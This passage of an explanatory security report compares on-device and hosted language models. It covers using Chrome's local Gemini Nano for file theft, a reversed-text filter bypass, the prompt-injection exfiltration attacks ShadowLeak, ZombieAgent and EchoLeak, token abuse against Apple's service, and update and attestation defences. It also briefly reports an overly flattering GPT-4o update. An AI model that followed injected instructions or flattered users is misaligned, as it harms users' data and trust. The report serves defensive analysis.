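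Even the 90% figure overstates how well the model would do on a real computer, where a much smaller share of files contain secrets than in the test. If the test had as many ordinary files as files with secrets, the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the ordinary ones. On a computer with 10,000 text files, 10 of which contained secrets, it would flag about nine of those 10 along with roughly 1,000 ordinary files. At 1.4 seconds each, reading all the files would take almost four hours. The intruder would still have only about 1,000 files to check instead of 10,000.

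The main experiment was a simulated theft. The model had to read a password from a picture of a note on a desk, unlock an encrypted archive with it, work out which of five files held a private key, and copy that file to another folder. It succeeded in 60% of trials when the researchers gave it only a general goal, and in 41 of 50 when they supplied a numbered plan and a checklist of finished steps. In two of the nine failures with the plan and checklist, it copied the wrong file. In the other seven, it misread the password at first and ran out of steps.

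With 50 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from 69% to 90%, and that range applies only to this one scenario. The task was partly easier than it sounds, since private keys usually begin with a standard line that a simple text search would find. A model helps with reading the note, which an ordinary script can't do without extra software. Fleshman and Lucas conclude that Gemini Nano is an unreliable planner but can carry out a plan that a person gives it.

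The trials produced no network traffic while the model was working. Malware that uses a hosted model has to contact the model's provider, so a company's security staff may see the connection and the provider can cancel the key. When malware uses the model on the victim's computer, there is no key to cancel, and Google receives no prompts that could reveal abuse. Defenders have to rely on what happens on the computer itself, such as a script starting Chrome in an unusual way. Windows Defender blocked a version of the researchers' program that could also take screenshots and move the mouse, but did not flag the smaller version.

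Chrome requires a click or similar action from the user before it first downloads the model. Fleshman and Lucas found ways around this requirement and reported them to Google on 10 November 2026. Google marked the report "Won't Fix". This follows from Chrome's threat model, the list of attackers its designers try to stop, which excludes programs already running as the user. According to Chrome's security guide, such a program "can do anything you can do".

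Google's position is reasonable as far as access is concerned, because an intruder who can run programs can already open the user's files and could install an open model. But installing one means downloading several gigabytes from an unfamiliar source, which security staff might notice, whereas Chrome's copy is already there and comes from Google. Using that copy also saves the intruder much of the work of reading the files.

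Since Chrome doesn't treat access to the model as a security boundary, the people who manage a company's computers have to decide who can use it. The researchers tested four settings that administrators can apply to Chrome:

| Setting | Does it stop an intruder from using the model? | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled, set to false | Yes | Web apps lose the built-in AI functions |
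| GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings, set to 1 | Yes, and it deletes the model | Chrome loses its on-device AI features |
| RemoteDebuggingAllowed, set to false | No, it blocks only one route | Tools that automate Chrome through its debugging interface stop working |
| DeveloperToolsAvailability, set to 2 | No, it blocks only one route | Web developers lose their debugging tools |

None of these restrictions is on by default. The two effective settings also block legitimate use of the model, so companies have to give up the feature to get the protection. An intruder with administrator rights could presumably undo either setting, but the study covered only intruders with ordinary user rights.

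Fleshman and Lucas suggest measures that would not require Google to change its threat model. Chrome could tell administrators which websites use the model and how often, and could show the user when the model is running, as it does with the camera. These measures would restore some of the counting that a server does, but the counts would go to the people responsible for the computer rather than the company that made the model.

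### A hosted service that doesn't keep the prompts

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to store no user data and to keep Apple from linking a request to an account. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examines how the part of the system on phones and Macs works.

A server has to read a prompt to answer it, and no cryptographic method can force a computer to delete what it has read. Apple therefore publishes the software that its servers run for outsiders to inspect, and the user's device checks an attestation of that software before sending a request. The request travels through another company's relay, which can't read it and hides the device's network address from Apple's server.

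Apple still needs to limit how much people use the service. An identity service gives each approved device a long-lived token, which the device exchanges for batches of one-time tokens to use for requests. Apple can limit how many one-time tokens it issues and can block a long-lived token. It uses blind signatures, which let it sign a token without seeing it, to avoid linking tokens to people.

A toy version uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. Apple signs a number by raising it to a secret power, here the seventh, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it. Suppose a phone needs a signature on the token 4.

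- The phone picks a random number, 8, and sends Apple 8³ × 4 = 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- Apple signs the 2. Since 2⁷ = 128, it returns the remainder, 29.
- The phone removes its random number by finding the value that gives 29 when multiplied by 8. That value is 16, since 8 × 16 = 128.
- To check the signature, Apple cubes 16 and gets 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, the token.

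Apple saw 2 and 29 when it signed, and sees 4 and 16 when the phone spends the token. A different random number would have turned another token into the same 2, so Apple can't tell which signing request the 4 came from. Real tokens work the same way, with numbers hundreds of digits long.

Apple normally lets only its own software send requests of any kind through its private interface to this service. The researchers turned off protections on their own Mac and wrote a chat program that could send them too. As with in-place use of a local model, the restriction was on a machine its owner controlled. The researchers then put thousands of benchmark questions to a model that Apple offers only for particular features.

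Apple enforced its limits on the server, though, so changing the Mac's software did not remove them. One long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, compared with the 61,700 prompts that a laptop can send to Gemini Nano. A second limit could disable a token for one or two months, and the researchers once triggered it with only 400 consecutive requests a day. They got enough capacity by collecting tokens from several devices in their laboratory, each of which could supply up to six before another limit applied.

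They also found gaps in the checks. The service accepted tokens that they had moved from a different Mac, and let them use a "one-time" token two to five times. One value sent with the requests could let the server handling them identify which came from the same long-lived token, which weakens the privacy claim. Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation, but did not change the checks.

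Private Cloud Compute keeps some of the protections of hosting without recording what people ask. Apple can count requests, cut off a heavy user, filter each prompt as it arrives and change the model for everyone, but it can't search a month of conversations for a pattern like the one in Anthropic's case.

### The case for leaving users unobserved

Providers use query records to find attackers, but the records mostly describe honest people, who ask about illnesses, debts and problems at work. A company that never receives these questions can't leak them, use them for another purpose or hand them to a court. Dittmar and colleagues note that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude store chat histories and use them to improve their models. An on-device model can help with a private letter without adding to those histories.

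Monitoring also exposes innocent people because abuse is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million accounts belong to attackers, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest users, so more than 99% of the conversations that staff then read would belong to honest users. A better detector would flag fewer honest users, but the imbalance is hard to remove when attackers are so few.

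Monitoring on the device, as Apple planned with NeuralHash, can intrude on privacy as much as monitoring on a server. *Bugs in our Pockets* warned that governments would press companies to look for more than clearly illegal pictures. Attackers can also study a detector more easily when it runs on their own machine, as the NeuralHash collisions showed.

Users can also find it hard to tell whether a query stays on their device. In the versions of macOS that Dittmar and colleagues tested, proofreading a text ran on the device, while summarising an email sent it to Apple's servers. The system did not tell users where a task ran and had no setting to restrict processing to local models. Someone who chose an Apple device to keep their messages off servers could therefore have sent them there without knowing.

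The harm from having no records depends partly on what the model can do. Gemini Nano needed a person's plan to complete a five-file theft reliably, so monitoring it could prevent only limited harm, while the privacy benefit applies to everyone who uses it. Fleshman and Lucas expect the error rate to fall, because vendors are trying to improve the reading and summarising skills an intruder would use. A more capable local model would make the lack of records more harmful, but people using it for private matters would have just as much reason to want their queries unrecorded.

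## Updating, withdrawing and revoking a shipped model

A company that can't see how people use its shipped model often learns of a weakness from outside researchers. It then has to get a fix onto each device separately, and it doesn't run those devices. New weights can change anything about the model but require a download of several gigabytes. A new adapter is much smaller and changes how the model behaves in one function. New filter rules are smaller still and don't change the model.

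### How long the fixes took

RSAC told Apple on 15 October 2025 about its attack on the iPhone's built-in model, which slipped harmful text past the filters by storing it backwards. Apple shipped protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026, 160 days later. RSAC doesn't say whether Apple needed that long to develop the fix or finished it earlier and held it for a scheduled release.

Hosted services have also been slow to fix flaws. The closest comparisons are attacks that, like RSAC's, hide instructions in an email or file for an AI assistant to read. In one of these, ShadowLeak, an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send private data from the user's Gmail account to the attacker. The security company Radware (2025) reported it to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and heard on 3 September that OpenAI had fixed it. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT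 Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August.

OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to the end of a web address, a common way to smuggle information out. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule. The attacker supplies a separate address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spells out the stolen data by opening those addresses in order. BugCrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days, but the fix took another 77 days.

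EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, took the longest to fix of the hosted cases. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*, Microsoft received the report in January 2025 and released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May.

| Flaw | Where the model runs | Time from report to fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter bypass in Apple's model | User's device | 160 days | RSAC |
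| EchoLeak | Microsoft's servers | About five months | The Decoder |
| ZombieAgent | OpenAI's servers | 81 days | Radware |
| ShadowLeak | OpenAI's servers | About 50 days, or 77 at most | ThaiCERT, Radware |

Four cases are too few to show whether hosted fixes are generally faster, and these flaws may not have been equally hard to fix. The cases do show that a provider can take months to fix a model on its own servers. Hosting makes more difference once the fix is ready. Microsoft patched EchoLeak on its servers, and SecurityWeek reported that customers didn't have to do anything. On 24 March, by contrast, iPhone owners were protected only if they installed the update.

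A hosted provider can also withdraw a model while it works on a problem. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. The dispute seems to have centred on whether people could jailbreak Fable 5, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. A script run by Willison (2026), which greeted Fable 5 about once a minute, got a reply at 6:57:59 p.m. Pacific time, but the service refused its request at 6:59:00. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

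Reverting to an earlier version is nearly as easy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an update to GPT-4o on 25 April made the model flatter users too much, and that the company began rolling it back three days later. Free users got the earlier version first, and paying users were due to get it later on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025). But nobody outside OpenAI could keep the discarded version.

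### How Chrome replaces Gemini Nano

According to Google's documentation, Chrome checks for a new model each time it starts and for new adapters every day, so someone who leaves the browser open for weeks may get a new adapter well before new weights. Each new model is a full download because the weights can differ a great deal between versions, and working out and applying the differences would be slow for such large files. Chrome 148 downloads 4.27 GB on machines with suitable graphics, so updating 10 million of them would mean sending about 43 million GB. This gives Google a reason to make small fixes in other ways.

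Chrome keeps using the old model while the new one downloads. It then swaps in the new model without restarting, and the next call uses it, though a prompt running during the swap may fail. Web pages can't check which version is installed, so developers can't stop their pages from using an old version they know is flawed. Android apps can look up the name of the phone's base model.

Google can put a new adapter on an existing base model, but a new base model always needs new adapters. A fix to the base therefore requires matching adapters for every function that uses them. A fix made only in an adapter is quicker to send, but it doesn't affect anyone who runs the base model by itself, as people did with the 2024 copies.

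Updates have the same requirements as the first download, except that Chrome doesn't repeat the check for free disk space if a model is already installed. The other requirements include what Google calls "unlimited data or an unmetered connection".

| Situation | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| The computer is offline | The old version keeps working |
| The connection is metered | The old version keeps working until the computer has a suitable connection |
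| Free space is below the level for a first download | Chrome can still update the model |
| Free space falls below a lower limit | Chrome deletes the model |
| The user or device hasn't met Chrome's other conditions, such as use of the AI functions, for 30 days | Chrome deletes the model |
| The hardware is too weak | Chrome never downloads the model |

When a computer runs short of space, Chrome deletes the model, which can happen in the middle of a session. This is inconvenient for developers but good for security, because the computer doesn't keep an outdated model. Chrome downloads the current version only when a page or extension next requests the model.

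An offline computer with an old model is in little danger from outsiders because few new web pages or emails reach it. A laptop on a metered mobile connection is in more danger because it still opens web pages, as does an office computer whose network blocks model downloads but not the rest of the web.

### Refusing the model or refusing the update

For a long time, users had no simple way to refuse Chrome's model. vvanglro hulk (2025) reported in *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* that Chrome downloaded the model again even after every related setting had been turned off and the folder deleted. Thomas Steiner of Google replied that this happened whenever a website called one of the functions, and that nobody could turn it off.

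Google began adding an off switch for Gemini Nano to Chrome in February 2026, but Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) found in May that many users still didn't have it. Those users could change two experimental settings and then delete the model's folder, though a later Chrome update might undo this. By August, according to Android Authority, the switch removed the model and stopped Chrome from reinstalling it.

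Company administrators have had firmer control through the Chrome policy described earlier, which deletes the model and blocks new downloads. STIG Viewer's *Google Chrome Current Windows Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025) requires administrators of US Defense Department computers to set this policy. Edge has an equivalent policy, which Microsoft says takes effect without a restart.

A more general setting stops Chrome from updating its components, including the model. Google and Microsoft mention deleting an existing model only in their descriptions of the specific policy. An administrator who turns off component updates after the model has been downloaded might therefore leave an old copy in use while believing that the computer has no AI features.

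On an ordinary connected computer, Google can replace the model without asking and delete it without warning. Google hasn't described a way to recall the model from every computer at once, but it could presumably disable the model through a Chrome update. Users can refuse the model entirely with an off switch. The switch has no option to keep an old version, but a user can copy the model's folder before the next update or block Chrome's access to the update server.

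### Phones with different versions

On Android, AICore keeps Gemini Nano up to date, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. However, not every phone gets the newest version. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists 31 phones and tablets where apps can send free-form prompts to nano-v2, and 29 where they can send them to nano-v3. Some fairly recent phones, including the Xiaomi 17, are on the older version.

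A fix that changes the weights of nano-v3 doesn't protect a phone running nano-v2. Google would have to test the same attack on both, and might need to train two fixes. A hosted provider can reduce this work by retiring an old model and moving its customers to the new one, but a phone maker can't move a customer to a version that the phone's hardware can't run.

Vendors also release updates in stages, in case the new version has a fault. Microsoft plans to take about two months to move Aion Instruct from testers to all eligible retail PCs. A company would probably release an urgent security fix faster, but releasing it to everyone at once would risk breaking a feature on millions of machines.

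### Updated devices and extracted copies

A simple calculation shows whom an update protects. Suppose that a tenth of devices never install it, and that each week 30% of the remaining unpatched devices do. After n weeks, the share still running the old version is

u(n) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7ⁿ

Suppose 10% of devices never update and 30% of the other unpatched devices update each week. Then 73% of devices remain unpatched after one week, 32% after four and 11% after twelve. An outsider who plants hidden instructions on a web page can affect only the unpatched devices that read it. If the page reached 10,000 users of a vulnerable app, about 3,200 would still be at risk after four weeks and about 1,100 after twelve. The 30% and 10% are illustrative, but some people always delay updates, so the number at risk rarely reaches zero. After the first few weeks, the vendor gains more by reaching the people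 who never update than by getting everyone else to update faster.

A device owner who wants the old version, perhaps because it refuses fewer requests, needs only one copy. That copy is just as useful whether 11% of devices have the old version or all of them do. Chrome replaces the model in its own folder but can't change a copy on another disk or on Hugging Face. The copy may also become more useful over time, as people find new jailbreaks for it and publish better software for running it.

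When Chrome's detector is updated, a scammer who tests fraudulent pages against it has to download the new version and practise again, because the old copy is no use for fooling a victim who has the new one. This can take real work. In experiments with Google's Gemma models, attacks evolved against one generation usually failed on the others. But the scammer gets the new model on the same terms as everyone else and can start practising on it the same day.

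Updates can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new files to find out what the vendor changed. If Apple added a phrase or a hidden character to its filter rules, for example, anyone able to decrypt the rules could see which trick Apple was trying to stop, then use it on people who hadn't updated. A hosted provider publishes no files to compare, and nobody is left on the old version.

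### Checking the phone before the download

A vendor can refuse a device only when the device requests something, and the first download is usually the best opportunity. Google doesn't allow AICore to connect to the internet directly, so a separate app, Private Compute Services, downloads AICore's models. According to Keverenge (2024), this app began requiring proof in 2024 that the phone was in its original state.

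The proof concerns the bootloader, the software that starts a phone and checks that its operating system is genuine. Many Android owners can unlock it to install a modified system, a common first step towards rooting the phone. The phone's secure hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, of whether the bootloader is locked. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* describes how the recipient checks the certificates that support the signature. The last certificate in the chain must belong to Google, and all of them must still be valid.

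A phone with an unlocked bootloader therefore doesn't get Gemini Nano. Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2025) reported that Google later stated this restriction in the documentation for its summarising function. This is the clearest case of a vendor applying an integrity check to a bundled language model. Keverenge also reported that users had already found ways to make an unlocked phone appear locked.

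The check also supports AICore's limits on use. AICore returns an error if an app sends too many requests in a short time or exceeds a longer-term quota, and it accepts requests only from the app on the screen. An ordinary app can't change these limits, but the owner of a rooted phone might. They resemble a hosted provider's rate limits, except that AICore enforces them on the phone and per app rather than per person.

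Unlocking the bootloader usually erases the phone, including any model on it, but an attacker who takes over the kernel of a locked phone may be able to copy a model that has already passed the check. Desktop Chrome is an easier route for an attacker who would be satisfied with its version of Gemini Nano, since Chrome appears to download that version without requiring a similar check.

According to Google, Private Compute Services also has a feature called Protected Download, which uses a public log to verify that a file is Google's official one. This protects the phone's user from a tampered model but doesn't stop anyone from copying the genuine one.

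### Checks when the app contacts a server

Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity let a developer's server check the app contacting it. With App Attest, the app creates a key in the phone's secure hardware, Apple certifies the key, and the app uses it to sign later requests. With Play Integrity, Google gives the server a verdict on whether the app is unmodified and the device is genuine. Neither check prevents a model from running offline, because no server is involved.

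They are more useful when the model's answer matters only to a server, as in the bank's selfie check. The bank could refuse any result that didn't come from a genuine, current copy of its app, which would make the old model useless there even if it stayed on people's phones. A fraudster could still practise on the old model, but would eventually have to fool the new one. It's unclear how many identity-check firms refuse results in this way.

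A vendor can also keep part of a feature on its servers. Google's Private AI Compute runs larger Gemini models in a protected part of its data centres, and TechInformed lists suggestions on the Pixel 10 and summaries in the Recorder app among the system's first uses. Google can patch or withdraw the server-side part as it would any hosted model, but that part doesn't work offline.

### Expiring keys and downgrade protection

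A vendor could ship an encrypted model with a key that expires after a week, then withdraw the model by refusing to renew the key when the device contacts a server. Part of this arrangement already exists in data centres. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a server releases a model's key only after checking fresh evidence about the machine requesting it. No vendor appears to have announced expiring keys for a phone or browser model. Apple's system for other developers' encrypted models, described earlier, fetches the key only once. Expiry would also break the promise that features work offline, and it would not stop an owner from using decrypted weights copied from memory before the deadline.

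Downgrade protection prevents a device from going back to older software. Apple must approve each iOS installation and normally stops approving old versions after a new one comes out. An iPhone owner who has installed iOS 26.4 therefore usually can't return to the version that RSAC attacked, though Mac owners are freer to install older systems.

No vendor appears to have announced similar protection for model files. The signed checksums in Chrome's model folder don't provide it, because old models have valid signatures too. A phone could store the lowest acceptable version number in secure hardware, raise it after each security fix and refuse to load anything older. This would stop an intruder from restoring a weaker model on a victim's phone, but an owner who had already copied the old weights to a laptop could still run them there.
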